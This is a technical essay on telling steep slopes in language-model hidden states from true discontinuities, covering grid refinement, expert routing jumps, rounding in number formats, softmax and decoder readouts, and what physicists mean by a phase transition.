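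Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that if the MLPs use a smooth activation function such as GELU, the last token's hidden state is a real-analytic function of the input embeddings. This property is stronger than continuity and means that the function equals its Taylor series near every point. A real-analytic function that is constant on any stretch of a straight line is constant on the whole line. So if the two ends of a straight input path have different hidden states, no plateau between them is exactly flat.

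Their main result is that if a model starts from random parameters and trains for any finite number of gradient steps, two different prompts have different last-token states with probability one. For a fixed pair of prompts, the squared distance between the two states is an analytic function of the parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different states. They also show that gradient descent can't map a set of parameters with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

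They then compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 after the last. Two texts on the same plateau therefore still have different states. The theorem doesn't give a minimum distance between them, so it is compatible with plateaus that look flat in any plot.

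### The grid test

A finer grid divides a spike into smaller steps if it is a steep slope, but if it is a jump, one step stays large however fine the grid gets. For example, the earlier sigmoid from 0 to 1 with rate $k = 100$ has a width parameter $w = 1/k = 0.01$. With a grid spacing of $s$, the step centred on the boundary has size $\tanh(s/4w)$.

| Grid spacing | Sigmoid: step | Sigmoid: slope | True jump: step | True jump: slope |
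|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 9.9 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.245 | 24.5 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.025 | 25.0 | 1 | 1,000 |

At a spacing of 0.1, the sigmoid and the jump are practically indistinguishable. At 0.001, the sigmoid's measured slope has settled at its true maximum of 25, while the jump's has grown in proportion to the number of steps.

An experimenter needs to refine only the part of the path around the spike. They run the model halfway between the two grid points, keep the half with the larger step in the hidden state, and repeat. Eleven extra runs reduce the spacing from 0.02 to below 0.00001. The larger step is always at least half the previous one, so the estimated slope never falls. If the slope is steep but continuous, the step eventually halves each time the spacing does, while at a jump it stops shrinking.

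The test can show that a boundary is a slope, but it can't prove that a boundary is a jump, because a slope narrower than the finest spacing tested would look the same. Claiming a discontinuity therefore also requires a mechanism that could produce it.

The grid test doesn't apply to a text sweep, because no text lies between "9 cases" and "10 cases". A large step between them is just a large distance between the hidden states of two separate inputs, so it is neither a slope nor a discontinuity. But Llama 3's tokeniser encodes each of these numbers as one token, so an experimenter could mix the embeddings of the two sentences and run the grid test along the path between them.

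### Routing between experts

Many large models use a mixture of experts, which replaces the MLP in some layers with several smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. A router gives each expert a score $z_i$ and selects the $k$ experts with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by a softmax over their scores. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the output is smooth as long as the selected set stays the same, and jumps where an expert in the set ties with one outside it.

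The size of the jump follows from the formula. Suppose a layer uses two experts, A always has the highest score, and C overtakes B. At the tie B and C have equal scores, so C takes over exactly the weight that B had, and A's contribution doesn't change. The output jumps by

$$\frac{e^{z_B}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}}\;\lVert E_C(x)-E_B(x)\rVert ,$$

where $E_B(x)$ and $E_C(x)$ are the two experts' outputs. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B and C, the weight is 0.27, so the layer's output jumps by about a quarter of the distance between the experts' outputs. If those outputs are similar, the result is a true discontinuity too small to appear as a spike.

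If a layer chooses different experts at the two ends of a path, the path must cross at least one tie. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that an input moving at random will eventually reach a tie, and that the first tie it reaches almost surely involves only two experts. A path through a model with many routed layers could contain many small jumps, each of which shifts the input to later layers.

Tran Huu and colleagues ran a grid test on a four-layer image classifier with 32 experts per layer, four of them active. They picked an input close to a tie with a large jump, moved it across the tie at a right angle, and measured the largest change in one output coordinate as the movements got smaller. The change didn't shrink towards zero. They then let experts just below the cut-off contribute with a weight that falls smoothly to zero, without changing the model's parameters, and the jump disappeared.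 A language model trained with this smoothing had a perplexity of 34.35 on test text, versus 35.52 with ordinary routing, although it used half an expert more per token on average.

*ReMoE* (2024) removes the jump in another way, by switching an expert off when its score falls to zero instead of when another expert overtakes it. The score is also the expert's weight, so the expert's contribution has already fallen to zero when it switches off.

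The interpolation experiments described earlier used dense models, so routing can't explain their boundaries. For a mixture-of-experts model, the experimenter should record the chosen experts at every α, and can also rerun the path with the choice of experts fixed. If the spike remains, routing at that point isn't its cause.

### Rounding

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. BFloat16, a 16-bit format in which many language models run, keeps eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring values is 0.0078 for numbers between 1 and 2, and 0.5 for numbers between 64 and 128. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) gives a bound for the resulting error when a computer evaluates a function $f$ at $x$, leaving out much smaller terms:

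$$\text{error} \;\le\; L\,\epsilon\lVert x\rVert + \epsilon\lVert f(x)\rVert .$$

The first term comes from rounding the input and the second from rounding the result. $L$ is the function's Lipschitz constant and $\epsilon$ is the relative rounding error of the format. If $L = 1$ and the input and the result both have length 100, the bound is 0.78 in BFloat16 and 0.00001 in Float32. A finer grid doesn't reduce either term, so below some spacing the step distances mainly measure rounding. The bound covers a single operation. Over a whole model, the errors can accumulate, though they also partly cancel.

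Suppose one coordinate of the mixed vector rises from 1 to 1.5 over 1,000 steps. In BFloat16 it can take only 65 different values, so it forms a small staircase, staying still for about 15 steps and then moving by 0.0078. Each stair would count as a discontinuity under the grid test alone. A large coordinate can produce stairs even on an ordinary grid. One that rises from 100 to 101 can only be 100, 100.5 or 101, so it moves in two jumps however many points the path has.

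In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) observed such staircases in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Using Float32, they moved the input embeddings along one direction in extremely small steps and computed a Lipschitz profile of the final hidden state. For both models and both sets of prompts, the median slope was exactly 0, while the mean slope was between 260,000 and 8.8 million. A peak-to-median ratio would be infinite here, even though the final state never moved more than 0.015 from where it started. GPT-OSS-20B routes tokens between experts, but Llama is dense and showed the same pattern.

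The results depended on the size of the push. At 0.1, the directions to which the model is most sensitive produced the largest responses, as they should. At 10⁻¹⁰, rounding dominated, so the direction hardly mattered. A typical 50-point path in Float32 takes steps far larger than 10⁻¹⁰.

Changing the number format helps identify spikes caused by rounding, because the width of a real boundary wouldn't depend on the format. When Islam and colleagues repeated the measurement in BFloat16, the effect appeared at larger pushes, and in 64-bit arithmetic it appeared only at smaller ones. They also show how to recover the true slope by adding tiny random pushes to both points and averaging the outputs. A single measurement gave a slope above 900, although the largest possible value at that point was 615. The estimate fell to about 600 with ten pushes and stayed there with 100.

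### When the readout makes the jump

Text is discrete, so anything measured from generated text must change in jumps. The SONAR model encodes a sentence as a vector of 1,024 numbers and can decode such a vector back into a sentence. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) mixed the SONAR vectors for "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library" and decoded the mixture at five values of α.

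| α | Decoded sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.25 | I like to run in the park. |
| 0.5 | I like to walk in the park. |
| 0.75 and 1 | I like to walk in the library. |

The vectors are evenly spaced on a straight line, but the text changes abruptly at two of the four steps and stays the same at the other two. A grid test on the text would find true discontinuities, but they would come from the decoder's choice of words. In a second example, a review of a restaurant with terrible food and slow service changed into one with excellent food and prompt service. At the midpoint the food was already excellent but the service was still slow, so the two opinions switched at different values of α.

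The top next-word prediction is also a discrete readout, and at very small scales it may switch back and forth many times instead of once. Islam and colleagues constructed an input at which Llama's two leading tokens were almost exactly tied, then changed it in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. About 16% of neighbouring points on their grid had different top tokens, because rounding determined which token scored higher.

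Probabilities are continuous, but the softmax that produces them can make an even change look abrupt. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, attribute a set of apparent phase transitions to this effect. Their path runs across training steps instead of α. They fine-tuned small models on ten contexts in which the correct word has a near-synonym as its rival, such as "longing" and "yearning". After each step they computed a score,

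$$\Phi = \sum_i p_i\,\big(G_{ig}^2 - G_{ic}^2\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and $G_{ig}$ and $G_{ic}$ are the cosine similarities of its embedding to those of the correct word and the rival. In SmolLM-360M, Φ for "longing" hardly moved for nine steps and then rose by 0.69 in one step, about 34 times the average. For "purpose", whose rival has a less similar embedding, the rise was gradual.

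Prakash and Dontabhaktuni tested whether such a jump reflects a sudden reorganisation of the token embeddings. They repeated the training with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and here left the token embeddings fixed. Most of the jumps became gradual. In SmolLM-360M the number of contexts with a jump fell from nine in ten to two, and in GPT-2 medium from seven to one. But some jumps remained, including several in Pythia-70M, so a jump in Φ doesn't require the embeddings to move. They conclude that the discontinuity exists only in the softmax readout.

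The experiment supports the claim about embeddings better than the claim about the softmax. LoRA still changes the hidden states, so they could have jumped. The main evidence that they didn't is that the logit gap between "longing" and "yearning" changed by only 0.009 at the step where Φ rose by 0.69. But the probability of "longing" went from about 0.5 to 0.95 at that step, and a softmax can't amplify such a small change that much. If no difference between two logits changes by more than $\delta$, the odds of any token change by at most a factor of $e^{\delta}$. Going from 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies the odds by 19, so some difference must have changed by at least 2.9. Either the logit of "longing" suddenly rose relative to those of other tokens, in which case the logits jumped too, or the reported gap is on a different scale from the logits that enter the softmax, which is possible because the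 paper defines the gap with embeddings scaled to length one.

The paper reports that Φ rises to 0.95, which is also hard to reconcile with its formula. The similarity between "longing" and "yearning" is 0.847, so a model that is certain of "longing" would have a Φ of $1 - 0.847^2 = 0.28$.

The same question is easier to settle on an input path, because the experimenter can record the late hidden state, the logits and the probabilities at every α and compare their profiles. If only the probabilities have a spike, the softmax produced it. As in the earlier yes/no example, a logit gap that changes evenly by 10 over the path gives the probability a slope of at most 2.5, so the softmax alone can't explain a slope of 25. Janiak, Finlayson and their colleagues found their boundaries in hidden states, before any softmax over the vocabulary.

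### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, summarise the usual definitions. A control parameter is a quantity the experimenter varies, such as temperature. An order parameter is a large-scale quantity that describes the system's state, such as the density of water. In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, as density does when water boils. In a second-order transition it grows continuously from zero, and its fluctuations become very large near the critical point.

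The strict definition of a phase transition also requires the number of particles to grow without bound. In a simple model with finitely many particles, each with a few possible states, every average is a ratio of finite sums of exponentials, so it changes smoothly with temperature. The change becomes perfectly sharp only in the infinite limit. Real water has so many molecules that nobody could distinguish its transitions from perfectly sharp ones.

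A toy magnet shows how the sharpness of a change can depend on a system's size. The magnet has $N$ parts, each pointing up or down, in a weak magnetic field $h$. If the parts are locked together, their average direction is $\tanh(Nh)$, in suitable units. At $h = 0.01$ this is 0.10 for 10 parts, 0.76 for 100 and 1.00 for 1,000, so the switch from down to up around $h = 0$ gets sharper as the magnet grows. If the parts are independent, the average is $\tanh(h)$, which is 0.01 at every size. Both curves are smooth for any finite $N$, but only the locked magnet's curve approaches a jump as $N$ grows.

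Machine-learning papers often use "phase transition" more loosely, for any abrupt qualitative change. Hong and Hong trained a character-level transformer with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and tracked the words it produced. At one point in training, several statistics changed together as the output went from fragments to real words. They call this a phase transition, but they studied only one model size, so they couldn't test whether the change would be sharper in larger models. They also cite a review in which Bahri and colleagues caution that the term is a metaphor in deep learning.

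Under the looser use, an apparent transition can also be an effect of the score. Hong and Hong recount an argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that many sudden gains in ability come from applying all-or-nothing scores to smooth improvement. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$ and an answer needs ten correct tokens, the chance of a correct answer is $p^{10}$. This chance rises from about 0.06 at $p = 0.75$ to about 0.35 at $p = 0.9$ and 1 at $p = 1$.

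### Does sharpening with size count?

On an input path, α can serve as the control parameter and relative distance as the order parameter. Janiak and colleagues found steeper boundaries in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. If a model's predicted word changes at a boundary, that fits the looser meaning of "phase transition". The strict meaning requires the boundary's width to keep shrinking towards zero as models grow, which two or three model sizes can't establish.

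Suppose the steepest slope is 10 at 1 billion parameters and 18 at 7 billion. A power law through these points predicts 36 at 70 billion and grows without limit. A curve that levels off at 20 fits the points equally well, but implies that the boundary never gets much narrower. Distinguishing the two requires a larger model and a finer grid, because the slope measured on a 50-point grid would be at most 31 for a sigmoid whose steepest slope is 36.

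Physicists test for a limit by comparing whole curves at different sizes, a method called finite-size scaling. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, includes it among the tools for analysing emergence in deep learning. If a transition at $\alpha_c$ sharpens as a power of the size $N$, the curves should all have the form

$$f_N(\alpha) = F\big((\alpha-\alpha_c)\,N^{b}\big), \qquad b > 0.$$

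Measurements at different $N$ would fall on a single curve if plotted against $(\alpha-\alpha_c)N^b$. The position $\alpha_c$ differs between pairs of texts, so the experimenter has to align the paths before combining them. If the boundary's width levels off at a fixed value, the measurements would no longer fall on one curve at large $N$.

It isn't obvious what $N$ should be for a language model. A larger magnet has more of the same parts, which follow the same rules, but a larger language model is a separate network that has learned different parameters. $N$ could be the number of parameters, the width, the depth or the amount of training, and these usually increase together.

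Increasing depth is the clearest mechanism for turning a steep boundary into a jump. In the earlier toy model, where every layer stretches differences at the boundary by a factor of 1.3, the steepest relative slope is 24.9 after 10 layers, about 376 after 20 and about 72,000 after 40. Every finite stack is continuous, but the boundary becomes a jump in the limit of infinite depth. This assumes that the stretch per layer stays the same as layers are added. If each of $L$ layers stretches differences by $1 + 2.6/L$ instead, the total stretch is 10.1 for 10 layers, 13.0 for 100 and never more than 13.5, so the boundary has a minimum width however deep the model is. Measuring the stretch per layer in trained models of different depths would show which case they are closer to.

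Useful evidence would therefore come from a series of models that differ in one kind of size, with the largest at least a hundred times the smallest and several training runs at each size. The experimenter would use the same pairs of texts throughout and refine the grid until each path's slope stopped rising. Physical systems with a first-order transition often switch at different points depending on the direction of the sweep, an effect called hysteresis. Testing for hysteresis can't help here, because a model that runs separately on each input isn't affected by the previous α and gives the same states in both directions.

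### What each label requires

| Label | What the experimenter has to show | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | One step is far larger than the others on the path, and larger than the largest steps on comparison paths | A high ratio caused by a median near zero |
| Boundary | The state changes little over several steps on either side, and the stretch between has a width that stays the same on finer grids | One large step with no plateaus around it |
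| Discontinuity | The step stops shrinking as the grid gets finer, remains the same size in a more precise number format, and has a known cause such as a switch of experts or a discrete readout | A step that is large at one grid spacing |
| Phase transition | A stated control parameter, order parameter and measure of size, with a width that shrinks towards zero as the size grows | An abrupt change in one model, or a steeper curve in the larger of two |
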